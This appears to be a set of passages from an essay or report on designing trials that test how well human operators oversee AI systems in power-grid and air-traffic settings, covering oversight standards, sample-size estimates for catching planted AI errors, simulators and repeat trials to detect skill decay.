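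*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding standards for oversight: people can take over when the AI fails, they can detect its errors, or they and the AI together can do better than either alone. To test the third standard, the trial also needs scenarios in which the AI acts alone and scenarios in which operators work without it. The scenarios should cover both quiet and busy conditions, because a design that works on a calm morning may fail during a storm. Conklin and colleagues propose measuring the catch rate relative to the operator's available capacity, which would make the two conditions easier to compare.

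Suppose operators catch 40 percent of errors with one design and 60 percent with the other. A simple comparison would need about 97 planted errors per design, or about 12 for each of eight operators, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If one scenario in four contains an error and each scenario takes 12 minutes, every operator would spend almost ten hours on each design. With an error in only one scenario in a hundred, each operator would spend 240 hours per design. The number of errors needed may be higher, because results from one person tend to resemble each other, or lower, because having everyone use both designs removes some of the variation. Several grid companies could share the testing.

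Air traffic control already has some of the equipment for such a test. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator in which qualified controllers can watch AI agents direct traffic, question them, intervene and replay the result. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) assess such agents using expert instructors and a certified course for trainee controllers. They aim to test the AI, but instructors could use similar standards to judge controllers and AI together. If the instructors saw only a replay of the traffic, they wouldn't know which design had produced it.

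Finally, the researchers should repeat the trial after several months, since Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Until then, half of the operators should work only with the gate and half only with dialog, so that the researchers can tell which design caused any change. With four people in each group, the trial could detect only a very large difference, which is another reason for companies to pool their operators. The second round should also include scenarios without AI, because operators may still catch errors well but have become slower at finding a remedy themselves.
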